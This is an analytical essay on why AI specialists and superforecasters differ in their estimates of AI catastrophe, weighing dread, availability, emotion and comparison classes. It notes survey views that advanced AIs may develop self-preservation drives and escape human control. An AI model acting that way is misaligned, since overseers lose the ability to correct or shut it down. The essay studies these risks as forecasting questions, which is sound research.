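| carries out medical diagnoses | 79 | 47 | 5 | 21 |
| helps criminals who misuse it | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
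| determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| is more intelligent than humans | −6 | 18 | 16 | 49 |
| escapes human control | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |

The experts gave higher likelihoods than the public on average, but much lower ones for the scenarios closest to catastrophe. For AI destroying humanity, the experts' average falls between the two lowest options, while the public's is almost exactly at the third lowest. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so their averages are rough, but a 56-point difference is too large to attribute to the small sample.

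Some of the difference may come from how the public used the scale. Members of the public gave AI destroying humanity an average benefit rating of −29, compared with −76 from the experts. Many of them probably chose answers near the middle whatever the question, since ordinary Germans are unlikely to see more benefit in extinction than AI researchers do. This would also have pulled their likelihood ratings towards zero. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because the public's average likelihood rating for AI escaping human control was above zero and the experts' was below it.

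American data show a similar pattern. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), registered US voters gave higher likelihoods than AI experts did for 18 large-scale AI risks. The voters also linked misuse of AI to political and economic harms, and those harms to catastrophe, while the experts treated some of these likelihoods as more independent. A general feeling about AI could explain the voters' links, but so could a belief that one kind of harm leads to another.

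A six-point scale is too coarse to show the disagreement between superforecasters and specialists. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% and someone who puts it at 3% could easily both choose the lowest option.

Both groups in the table rated AI destroying humanity as less risky than AI helping criminals. They also rated it as less risky than AI knowing everything about them, which scored 74 among experts and 61 among the public. Respondents are unlikely to have meant that a loss of privacy is worse than extinction. Some probably lowered their risk rating because they thought extinction unlikely, while others may have been thinking of risks to themselves in everyday life. A rating of "risk" doesn't show which meaning people had in mind, as was also the case with nuclear power in Norfolk.

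Respondents asked only about "AI" have to choose which of these scenarios to think about. The experts' average risk ratings ranged from −60 for a humorous AI to 78 for criminal misuse. Two people who agree about every scenario could still rate "AI" very differently if one is thinking of a chatbot and the other of a weapon.

Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, saw the same problem. They first had 291 people rate AI in general, which scored 3.0 for risk and 3.9 for value to society on five-point scales. They then studied specific applications, which fell into six clusters by perceived risk and value. Medical applications such as assisted surgery were rated the riskiest.

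In the German data, medical diagnosis scored below average for risk in both groups. This is compatible with the result from Gabbiadini and colleagues, because they had used a pretest with 224 Italian students to narrow 95 applications to the 25 that the students knew best and recognised as AI. Surgery may well look like the riskiest item on a list of familiar products, but it would have been less likely to rank first on a list that included warfare and extinction. Because the list was limited to familiar products, their classification also can't show how people see superintelligence.

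Other researchers have asked about present and future dangers separately. DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities, reports that Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi surveyed over 10,000 people in the US and UK in experiments with different messages about AI. Participants were more concerned about immediate risks, such as job loss and discrimination, than about AI threatening humanity. An extinction scenario is surely more dreadful than a biased hiring tool, so people's concern evidently depends on more than how dreadful an outcome is. They may think discrimination is much more likely.

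Some evidence, however, suggests that each person does have a general level of worry about AI. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies and teaches reasoning, asked people about 16 concerns, from job losses to plagiarism, and found one dominant factor behind the answers. People who worried more about one concern tended to worry more about the rest. As with the older hazards, such differences between people are compatible with large differences between scenarios.

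A general question about AI may be a reasonable way to compare how worried people are, but it is a poor measure of how much anyone dreads the particular event in a forecasting question.

### Direct ratings of dread, novelty and control

Brauner and colleagues place their work in the psychometric paradigm, but they asked about risk, benefit and likelihood, and had no scale for dread or novelty. Other AI studies apply it this loosely too. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* introduces the paradigm and then measures how objective a task seems and how risky an AI's errors would be.

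A data set from Basel comes much closer to the original method. For *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence and nuclear energy. Each of 2,360 people rated 20 risks on nine scales that closely match those of 1978, including dread, novelty and control, so each risk received about 47 ratings per scale. Another 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were.

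These ratings put AI and nuclear energy on the same scales, so researchers can compare the two directly. Hussain and colleagues were instead testing whether computer models of word meaning can predict how risky people find things. The nine scales accounted for 82% of the variation in average riskiness.

The data have three weaknesses as a guide to AI. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting them on October 10, 2022, before ChatGPT launched. AI has probably become more familiar since then, as nuclear power did between 1978 and 2013. Participants also saw only the words "artificial intelligence", with no scenario. Finally, the dread question was about whether "individuals" can reason calmly about the risk, so, like the 1978 question, it doesn't measure the respondent's own dread.

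Dread and unfamiliarity were also harder to separate here than in the early studies. Two dimensions captured almost 80% of the variation in the nine scales, and the first accounted for most of that. Newness and ignorance among the people exposed were at least as closely related to this first dimension, which resembles dread, as to the second. If AI scored high on the first dimension, part of the reason could be that AI is new.

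*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* argues that novelty has little effect on risk perception and that researchers have not measured dread properly.

Most of the remaining evidence concerns ordinary products. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* covers 64 studies of AI built for specific tasks, mainly in health, consumer behaviour and finance. It lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the factors that influence perceived risk. Privacy is a reasonable concern for someone deciding whether to let an app read their medical records, but it has little to do with whether AI will kill 10% of humanity.

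### Nobody has asked the forecasters about dread

No published study appears to have collected both dread ratings and catastrophe probabilities from the same AI experts or superforecasters. The large forecasting studies have the probabilities, and the Basel data have dread ratings from the public.

The Delphi study of 272 experts is perhaps the closest evidence, because it collected both concerns and estimates. Noetel reports that when the experts chose the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most, they most often picked weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and the centralisation of power (24%). Both also ranked near the top for severity. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth for concern but only twentieth of 24 for severity.

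Even among experts, the risks that cause the most concern can therefore differ from those rated most severe. One possible reason is that some risks come to mind more easily than others. Another is that the experts chose their concerns from all 24 risks but rated severity only for risks in their own field, so the two rankings come partly from different people. Concern also differs from dread, since a person can calmly decide that a risk deserves attention.

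To work out how much of the gap between superforecasters and specialists comes from dread, researchers would need two numbers. One is how much more the specialists dread AI catastrophe, in standard deviations (*d*). The other is how much each standard deviation of dread multiplies the odds a person gives (*k*). If dread works the same way in both groups, its contribution to the odds ratio between them is *k* to the power *d*. To produce the whole factor of 8.1 from the 2022 tournament:

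- with *d* = 2, each standard deviation of dread would have to multiply the odds by 2.8
- with *d* = 1, by 8.1
- with *d* = 0.5, by 66

Nobody has measured either number. The German data can't supply *d* because they include no superforecasters and no dread scale. In those data, academic AI experts gave AI destroying humanity a lower risk rating than the public did, so people who work on AI may not be unusually frightened of it, though superforecasters could be even less frightened.

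If a study measured both dread and probability estimates and found them unrelated within each group, dread could hardly explain why individuals disagree. A strong correlation would be harder to interpret, because believing that a catastrophe is likely can also cause dread. High dread also does not always come with a high probability estimate. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of nuclear war, which people dread greatly but consider fairly unlikely.

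Researchers could start by correlating risk and likelihood ratings for the extinction scenario alone in the German data, which are public. With about 25 experts, however, only a correlation above roughly 0.4 would be statistically significant.

The LEAP panel would be a better place to look, since its members already give probabilities of catastrophe and would only need to answer a few more questions. Older studies of other hazards found average correlations between dread and rated risk of 0.19 and 0.38 across individuals. A survey needs about 215 people for an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation, and about 52 for the larger. LEAP's second wave included 277 specialists, enough to detect either, but its 58 superforecasters would be enough only for the larger.

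## How a feeling of dread could change a probability estimate

Even if LEAP's members rated their dread of AI catastrophe and the ratings correlated with their probability estimates, the correlation would not explain how dread could change an estimate. Psychologists have proposed several ways, some of which would raise an estimate and some of which would lower it.

### Judging by a quick feeling

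People tend to rate a technology as less risky the more beneficial they think it is, even though actual risk and benefit should if anything rise together, because societies usually ban or abandon activities that are both dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people who liked a technology rated its risks low and its benefits high, while those who disliked it did the reverse.

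Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risks and the benefits of a technology from their general feeling about it. They called this shortcut the affect heuristic. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, describe affect as a quick sense, not necessarily conscious, that something is good or bad. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic's group calls such reactions "risk as feelings", in contrast to the slower "risk as analysis".

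If feeling is faster than analysis, people in a hurry should rely on it more. To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 Australian psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items such as cars and chemical plants. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds per rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. Across students, the correlation between an item's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcohol, it was −0.71 under pressure and 0.07 without. When the researchers instead correlated each student's own ratings across items, the difference was smaller (−0.45 under pressure and −0.33 without) and only borderline significant.

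In a second experiment, more than 200 students in Oregon rated three technologies on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text didn't mention benefits. But the texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction on only half of the individual trials. On those trials, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time and the opposite way 23% of the time.

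Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the US and UK. They found the same link between risk and benefit, except that reading about low benefits didn't change risk ratings. But they point out that neither their study nor the original shows that affect produces the link. Readers may instead have reasoned that an industry with a good safety record is probably well run and therefore useful.

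All of these participants rated "risk", which can mean more than probability. An older experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) is closer to forecasting. Their participants read a newspaper-style report of someone's death and then estimated how often various misfortunes occur. The report raised their estimates even for misfortunes unrelated to the death, and a happy story lowered estimates. So feelings can apparently change numerical estimates of frequency too, at least among people who have only a vague idea of the right answer.

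The time-pressure result suggests that affect should matter less when people think for longer. XPT participants had four months, compared with 5.2 seconds in the time-pressure study, and wrote out their reasons. Their AI specialists still gave a median of 3% for extinction, not far below the 5% that ESPAI's respondents gave to a similar question in a questionnaire. The studies differ too much for a proper comparison, but they provide no evidence that months of deliberation sharply lower such estimates.

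### How easily the outcome comes to mind

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily examples of it come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, expect vivid news stories about AI's present harms to make those harms seem more common than they may be. AI has never caused human extinction, so anyone who estimates the probability of that has to imagine it rather than remember an example.

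Imagining an event can make it seem more or less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine catching it. The symptoms were either easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, or vague, such as an inflamed liver. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch the disease. Students who tried to imagine the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than students who had only read about them.

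People could find an AI catastrophe either easy or hard to imagine. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public finds it abstract because nobody has experienced anything like an AI takeover. Films such as *The Matrix* provide images of one, but they may also leave audiences with the impression that such things happen only in films.

Specialists who have spent years working through takeover scenarios can presumably picture a takeover more easily than a superforecaster who starts from how often past catastrophes occurred, and this could contribute to the gap between the two groups' estimates. But the specialists will also have learned many arguments in that time, which could raise their estimates even if being able to picture a takeover easily had no effect. This explanation also overlaps with the affect heuristic, since Finucane and colleagues note that whatever comes to mind may carry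 a good or bad feeling with it.

### Fear and anger

The affect heuristic distinguishes feelings only as good or bad. Fear and anger are both bad feelings, but Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that they had opposite effects on estimates of risk. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates, while angry people gave optimistic ones, closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. This was true both of emotions people already had and of emotions the researchers induced.

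Their explanation is that each emotion comes with a way of seeing a situation. A frightened person sees it as uncertain and out of their control, whereas an angry person feels sure of what happened and able to do something about it. If so, what matters for an estimate of AI risk is less how bad AI makes someone feel than whether they feel that anyone can control it. (Some survey questions mention loss of control explicitly, which may encourage this feeling.)

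After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested the idea on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. Fear raised their estimates of risk and anger lowered them, according to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Men's estimates were also less pessimistic than women's, and differences in emotion accounted for 60% to 80% of that gap. Dread would have to do something similar to explain most of the gap between superforecasters and specialists, so this result shows that such a thing is possible. (As with dread, some of the fear could be a result of the higher estimates.)

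A recent replication found the contrast between fear and anger only for some kinds of event. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, measured how prone 780 Americans were to each emotion and asked about their chances of experiencing 23 life events. For good events, such as doubling their income, angrier people were more optimistic and more fearful people less so, as in the original study. But for bad events, such as cancer or a stolen car, angrier people and more fearful people were both more pessimistic. In the analysis that included fear, anger and happiness together, the coefficients for optimism about bad events were −0.22 for fear and −0.20 for anger.

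Because extinction is a bad event, someone who is furious with AI companies should give a lower estimate of its probability if the original theory is right, and a higher one if the replication is a better guide. The replication did not include the experiment that induced emotions, so it can't show whether anger causes the pessimism.

Both studies of life events also asked people about their own chances compared with other people's. *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates* reviews research on people's tendency to judge their own risk as lower than other people's, and lists negative mood, anxiety and perceived control among the things that change it. Extinction would affect everyone, so there is no one whose risk a forecaster could compare with their own, and some of what these experiments measured may not apply to a forecast for humanity.

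### When a feeling changes how much a probability matters

Dread can change what people do about a probability and leave the probability itself alone. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a short, painful electric shock. These were the median answers:

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
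| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Students were willing to pay 18 times as much to avoid losing money when the loss became 99 times as likely, but less than 50% more to avoid the shock when its probability rose by the same factor. They would already pay a lot to avoid a small chance of the shock. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect, in which people with strong emotions attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is.

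Rottenstreich and Hsee gave the students the probabilities, so the feeling can't have changed their estimates. Likewise, a researcher who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% may demand drastic precautions because they dread extinction, even if dread didn't affect their estimate. Strong support for precautions is therefore poor evidence that a person's estimate is inflated.

Probability neglect could still affect estimates indirectly. If 1% and 0.01% feel equally frightening, a respondent may not choose carefully between them. In a forecasting study, this would make a large difference because 1% is a hundred times 0.01%.

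This is also a reason to keep ratings of concern separate from probabilities. Besides its questions about extinction, ESPAI asked researchers how much concern various AI scenarios deserve. For six of them, including misinformation, authoritarian control and worsening inequality, more than half thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. A respondent might choose "extreme" because a scenario seems likely, because it would be terrible, or both, and readers can't tell which from the answers.

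### Pushing the thought away

Dread could also lower people's estimates, because they may prefer not to take a dreadful outcome seriously. Trippenbach and colleagues base their version of this argument on terror management theory, according to which people defend themselves against reminders of death by minimising them, avoiding them or clinging to their existing beliefs. On this view, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches people's attention and then gives them a motive to reject it.

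The experimental support for terror management theory is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2022, a group of 21 laboratories reported that they had tried to replicate one of its classic findings, that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview, and found no effect. The experiment didn't measure probability estimates, so it doesn't rule out that some people push thoughts of extinction away. But the theory's current evidence is too weak to justify attributing a superforecaster's low estimate to fear of death.

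People can also dismiss an outcome because it sounds absurd. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) collects examples from the press, including a *Washington Post* article that called AI extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. This reaction might be a defence against an unpleasant idea. It might also be a reasonable rule of thumb, because many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far.

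If dread leads a forecaster to dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, their estimate could well be zero or an absurdly small number. Nearly all the zeros in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) came from superforecasters, which fits dismissal but equally fits an unemotional judgment that the event is too unlikely to distinguish from zero.

Since dread can push estimates both ways, it could create a gap even between groups who feel it equally strongly. Suppose two people both believe, on the arguments, that the chance of AI extinction is 1%. Dread triples the odds that one of them reports, while the other recoils from the idea and reports odds three times too low:

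- odds of 0.0101 × 3 = 0.0303, or a probability of 2.9%
- odds of 0.0101 / 3 = 0.0034, or a probability of 0.34%

These figures are very close to the XPT medians of 3% and 0.38%. Because the example is invented, the match isn't evidence for anything, but the example shows why measuring dread alone couldn't determine which group is biased. Dread could inflate one group's estimates and deflate the other's even if specialists and superforecasters dread AI equally. A researcher who found equal dread might wrongly conclude that dread doesn't matter.

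If dread raised some estimates within a group and lowered others, the effects would mostly cancel in the median but widen the spread of answers. Individual forecasts do vary hugely, but this is weak evidence for such an effect because nearly any other explanation would also fit.

### Experts have feelings about their subject too

Paul Slovic and his collaborators tested whether training removes affect from professional judgments, in an unpublished study of members of the British Toxicological Society that Slovic has described in later reviews. The toxicologists first gave each of 30 chemicals, such as aspirin and benzene, a quick rating from bad to good. They then judged the risk of being exposed to each chemical at less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator.

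At a hundredth of its limit, every chemical should be about equally harmless, because more poisonous chemicals have stricter limits. Yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to give higher risk ratings to the chemicals they had rated as bad. The median correlation between how good they rated a chemical and how risky they rated it was −0.50.

Some of them may have had good reasons. A toxicologist who thinks that carcinogens have no safe dose, or that regulators are too lenient about dioxin, should rate those exposures as riskier. It's harder to believe that nearly all of them had such reasons. The result also seems at odds with the older study in which 15 experts' risk ratings mainly followed the number of deaths. Perhaps experts rely on their feelings only when they have no statistics, and forecasters of AI extinction have none.

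The toxicologists' correlations compare one person's ratings of different chemicals, so they don't show that affect explains why two toxicologists disagree about the same chemical. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on AI specialists or superforecasters, though it wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could ask them for a quick good-or-bad rating of several AI systems, and then for the risk from versions far too weak to do any harm. Participants who still gave higher risk estimates for the systems they had rated worse would show the same pattern as the toxicologists.

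### Frightening headlines about AI

The largest experimental test of these ideas on AI is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in all, they tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, and found no consistent evidence that it does. The experiments also show how frightening material affects people's views of extinction itself.

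One group read five news headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the extinction headlines raised the ratings for existential risks by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this rise was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

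The headlines had a small effect, and it's unclear how much of it came from fear. Someone who reads five serious-looking news stories about AI extinction also learns that other people take the possibility seriously, and might sensibly raise their estimate a little for that reason.

The wording of the question is another problem, because asking whether AI *will* cause extinction is different from asking whether it *could*. Hoes and Gilardi noticed that their first measure might mix up likelihood and impact, so their later studies also asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The article's main text gives the effect of the extinction headlines on perceived capability, but not on the perceived likelihood of existential risks, which would be the closest thing to a forecast.

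In the third study, participants rated existential risks as less likely than present harms but about equal in impact. The impact ratings are hard to take literally. People who rate the end of humanity as no more significant than biased algorithms may not be thinking about it in any detail, which is roughly what one would expect if they were avoiding the thought. They may also have just picked a high number for anything that sounded bad.

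A message test by Trippenbach and colleagues suggests something similar. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI on six themes, four messages at a time, and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst.

They attribute the low scores to the threat being diffuse and long-term, with no immediate personal stakes. An aversion to reminders of death would explain the scores less well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher, even though those weapons are nearly as deadly. Either way, the test measured which message people find most persuasive, not what they believe. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could still be more moved by a message about their children, or think that writing to their representative about jobs is more likely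 to achieve something.

Neither study included forecasters. An AI specialist has probably read hundreds of articles about extinction, so five more headlines are unlikely to have much effect. If frightening material has shifted specialists' estimates, it presumably did so years before anyone surveyed them, and a brief experiment would miss the shift.

### People who rate one risk high rate others high

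In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute found that estimates were highly correlated across topics. Participants who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Those who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower probabilities for catastrophe and extinction from every source. Whatever makes some participants' estimates higher than others' evidently affects their estimates of other risks as well as AI.

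A general tendency to see the world as dangerous would produce this pattern. In Johnson and Tversky's experiment, a sad story raised estimates for all kinds of misfortune, and a lasting tendency to worry might do the same. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested giving participants a personality test, and predicted that those most concerned about AI would score higher on neuroticism and on openness to unusual ideas. This is a good suggestion because the test would take little effort and could show that the prediction is wrong.

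A shared worldview would produce the same correlation even if feelings had no effect. Someone who thinks governments handle new dangers badly has reason to worry about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. One risk can also increase another. If AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen, a person who expects very capable AI should also raise their estimate for biological threats.

A more mundane but plausible explanation is that people differ in how they use small probabilities. Some people never write anything below 1%, and they will give higher estimates than people willing to write 0.001% for every unlikely event, including ones that frighten nobody. Combining specialists and superforecasters in one sample could also produce part of the correlation, because specialists gave higher estimates on most risks.

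The medians for nuclear war weaken the case for an explanation specific to AI. Superforecasters gave extinction from nuclear war a median probability of 0.074%, and specialists on that subject gave it 0.55%. That is an odds ratio of 7.5, almost as large as the 8.1 for AI extinction, although in percentage points the groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Dread of AI in particular can't explain the gap on nuclear war, but dread of catastrophes in general might, and so might worldview or habits in using numbers.

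People's habits in using numbers should matter most for very small probabilities. This fits the two groups' estimates for catastrophe from any cause, which were much higher and much closer together. Researchers could check this explanation by asking the same people about rare but harmless events, such as a particular obscure record being broken in a given year. If the people with high estimates for extinction also gave high estimates for these events, dread would explain little of the difference between the groups.

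## Unfamiliarity: a hazard without precedent and a respondent without background

An AI catastrophe can be unfamiliar in two senses. None has ever happened, so it is new to everybody, including people who have studied AI for decades. The arguments about it can also be new to a respondent. The psychometric factor combines the two, but they are worth separating in forecasts, because someone can know every argument about AI extinction and still have no past cases to base an estimate on.

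### Choosing something to compare AI with

Forecasters often start from a comparison class, a set of past cases that seem similar, and ask how often the event happened in it. Grace and colleagues list this among several "noisy methods" for forecasting AI, along with extrapolating trends, testing current systems and analysing how agents behave. For AI catastrophe, the estimate can depend almost entirely on which class the forecaster chooses.

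Past technologies are one candidate. None of them has killed 10% of humanity within a few years. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like this into a probability: if an event happened in *k* of *n* past cases, the rule puts its chance in the next case at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The added 1 and 2 prevent an estimate of exactly zero for something that just hasn't happened yet. When *k* is 0, the answer depends on how many technologies the forecaster counts:

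- 20 technologies give 1/22, or 4.5%
- 100 give 1/102, or 1%
- 1,000 give 1/1,002, or 0.1%

So the fact that no technology has caused such a catastrophe supports an estimate near zero only if the list of technologies is long. A long list has to include things like the zip fastener, which tell us little about AI. A list of 20 could be limited to better comparisons, such as electricity and nuclear weapons, but then the 4.5% mostly reflects the rule's starting assumption that every long-run frequency is equally likely. No list could include a technology that had caused extinction, because nobody would be left to count it.

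Another candidate is what happens to a species when a more capable one arrives. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread across Europe, although researchers still disagree about how far modern humans were responsible. Rats and pigeons, however, have thrived by living near people. If a forecaster counts ten such species and finds that five died out, the rule gives 6/12, or 50%.

This comparison is imperfect because no displaced species on the list had designed its successor, whereas people choose how to train an AI and may be able to switch it off. But an AI that pursued its own goals and outthought people at everything wouldn't be much like electricity either.

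A forecaster doesn't have to pick one class. They can give some weight *w* to the possibility that, by 2100, AI will behave like a more capable species, and the rest to the possibility that it will remain a technology like the others. With the 50% and 0.1% from above:

*estimate = w × 50% + (1 − w) × 0.1%*

- *w* = 0.56% gives an estimate of 0.38%
- *w* = 5.8% gives 3%
- *w* = 50% gives 25%

The first two weights are just the ones that reproduce the XPT medians for superforecasters and AI specialists. With these weights, two people could agree completely about past technologies and past species and still give forecasts that differ by a factor of eight, because one thinks there is about a 1 in 180 chance that AI will turn out like a rival species and the other thinks the chance is about 1 in 17.

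In the example's 3% estimate, all but a tenth of a percentage point comes from the comparison with species. Changing the risk assigned to ordinary technologies from 0.1% to 0.01% would therefore hardly affect the estimate. The weight given to each comparison matters far more, and there is no record from which to calculate it.

Novelty can push estimates in either direction. Some people treat the lack of a precedent as evidence that catastrophe is very unlikely, while others think it makes any very low estimate overconfident. Fear or disbelief could also affect how much weight someone gives to the rival species.

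### Tools and agents

AI experts seem to disagree about which comparison is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) set out to explain why computer scientists' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called P(doom), range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effectively zero. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part.

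Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Those who thought future AIs would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Others expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls these views "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent", and says people with the second view see future AIs as more like species than tools.

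This is close to the choice between comparison classes in the example. But the evidence for two separate camps is weaker than the labels suggest. Correlations between statements would look the same if experts were spread evenly between the two views. The camps must also overlap, since 77% of participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both.

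The survey also didn't collect probability estimates, so it can't show whether people who see AI as an agent give estimates twice as high as the others or a hundred times as high.

### Does knowing less make AI seem more dangerous?

If unfamiliar hazards seem riskier, one might expect people who know little about AI to fear it more than people who know a lot. The older rating studies gave only weak support for this.

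Many AI researchers seem to believe that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstandings of AI research. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far this was true in the 2023 round of ESPAI, 44% said "to a large extent" and another 11% said "almost entirely".

AI researchers' own answers don't fit very well with the idea that unfamiliarity raises concern. A 2023 Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered US voters found that the third who had tried AI were generally less concerned about it than the rest. But as Grace and colleagues point out, the AI researchers in ESPAI were about as concerned as the voters who had never tried it. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions, but it doesn't show concern falling steadily as experience rises.

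### How much thought AI researchers had given the subject

ESPAI also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about this "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a median probability of 9%, while those who had given it little or very little thought gave 5%. The psychometric idea predicts the opposite.

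The odds ratio between 9% and 5% is 1.9, and even that may overstate the difference. People like round numbers, so few answer 6%, 7% or 8%, and a group's median can jump from 5% to nearly 10% when a handful of people change their answers. On the plainest of the three extinction questions, 47% of all respondents answered 10% or more, and the median was 5%. If slightly over half of a group answered 10% or more, its median would be at least 10%.

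A much more dramatic version of the result appears in the preprint, where Grace and colleagues compare the same two groups on the question about long-run outcomes. These are the shares of each group that gave an outcome more than 10%:

| Outcome | Little or very little thought (621 people) | A lot or a great deal of thought (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Extremely bad | 34% | 71% |

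These figures can't all be right. Another table in the preprint gives both groups a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes, but if 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median must also be above 10%. The figures for extremely good outcomes conflict as well. The people who had thought a lot have a median of 15%, but supposedly only 41% of them answered above 10%.

Exchanging the 41% and the 71% removes both conflicts. (One small mismatch remains, since 68% of the group that had thought little gave extremely good outcomes "more than 10%" but the group's median is exactly 10%. It disappears if the table counted answers of 10% or more, as a related chart in the preprint does.)

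The overall results also suggest that the two figures were swapped. Of the 2,704 people who answered the question, 38%, or about 1,020, put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10% or more. If the printed shares were right, about 1,000 of those people would be in the two groups above, leaving only about 20 among the other 970 respondents. It's hard to believe that only 2% of the people in between gave such an answer when 34% and 71% of the groups on either side did. With the two figures swapped back, the share for everyone else is about 37%, which fits between 34% and 41%.

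The journal version, published in October 2025, repeats both tables unchanged, and Grace and colleagues still describe the people who had thought more as "substantially more likely" to give extremely bad outcomes a probability over 10%. The anonymised answers are public, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so a recount could settle the matter. Until somebody publishes one, quoting the 71% would be a mistake. The true figures are probably 41% against 34%, an odds ratio of 1.3 instead of the 4.8 that the printed figures imply.

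The corrected figures also change the result's meaning. In the printed figures, people who had thought more were much more pessimistic and much less optimistic, as one would expect if they had developed a general bad feeling about AI. In the corrected figures, they were slightly more likely to give high probabilities to extremely bad outcomes and also to extremely good ones (71% against 68%). Their median for extremely good outcomes was also higher, at 15% against 10%. A belief that AI will change the world a great deal, for better or worse, would raise both estimates, while a general bad feeling would not.

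Respondents with more experience in their field were slightly less concerned. Among all respondents, 58% put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. The share was 54% among those with at least five years in their current field, 51% among those with at least ten and 48% among those with at least twenty. Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority makes little difference, which seems fair. The small decline could mean that familiarity with the technology is reassuring. It could also mean that worried researchers leave, or that people who joined recently heard more about extinction before they started.

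### Familiarity with the ideas of AI safety

Field measured knowledge more directly, by asking participants how well they knew four AI safety concepts and four ordinary machine learning concepts. One of the safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying in existence.

According to the survey's abstract, only 21% of participants had "heard of" instrumental convergence, but this understates what they knew. In the detailed results, 21% knew the concept well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so at least 37% knew something about it. More participants, 47%, knew the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests) well or fairly well.

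People who knew the safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

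Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. A correlation of −0.23 is weak support for this, since familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

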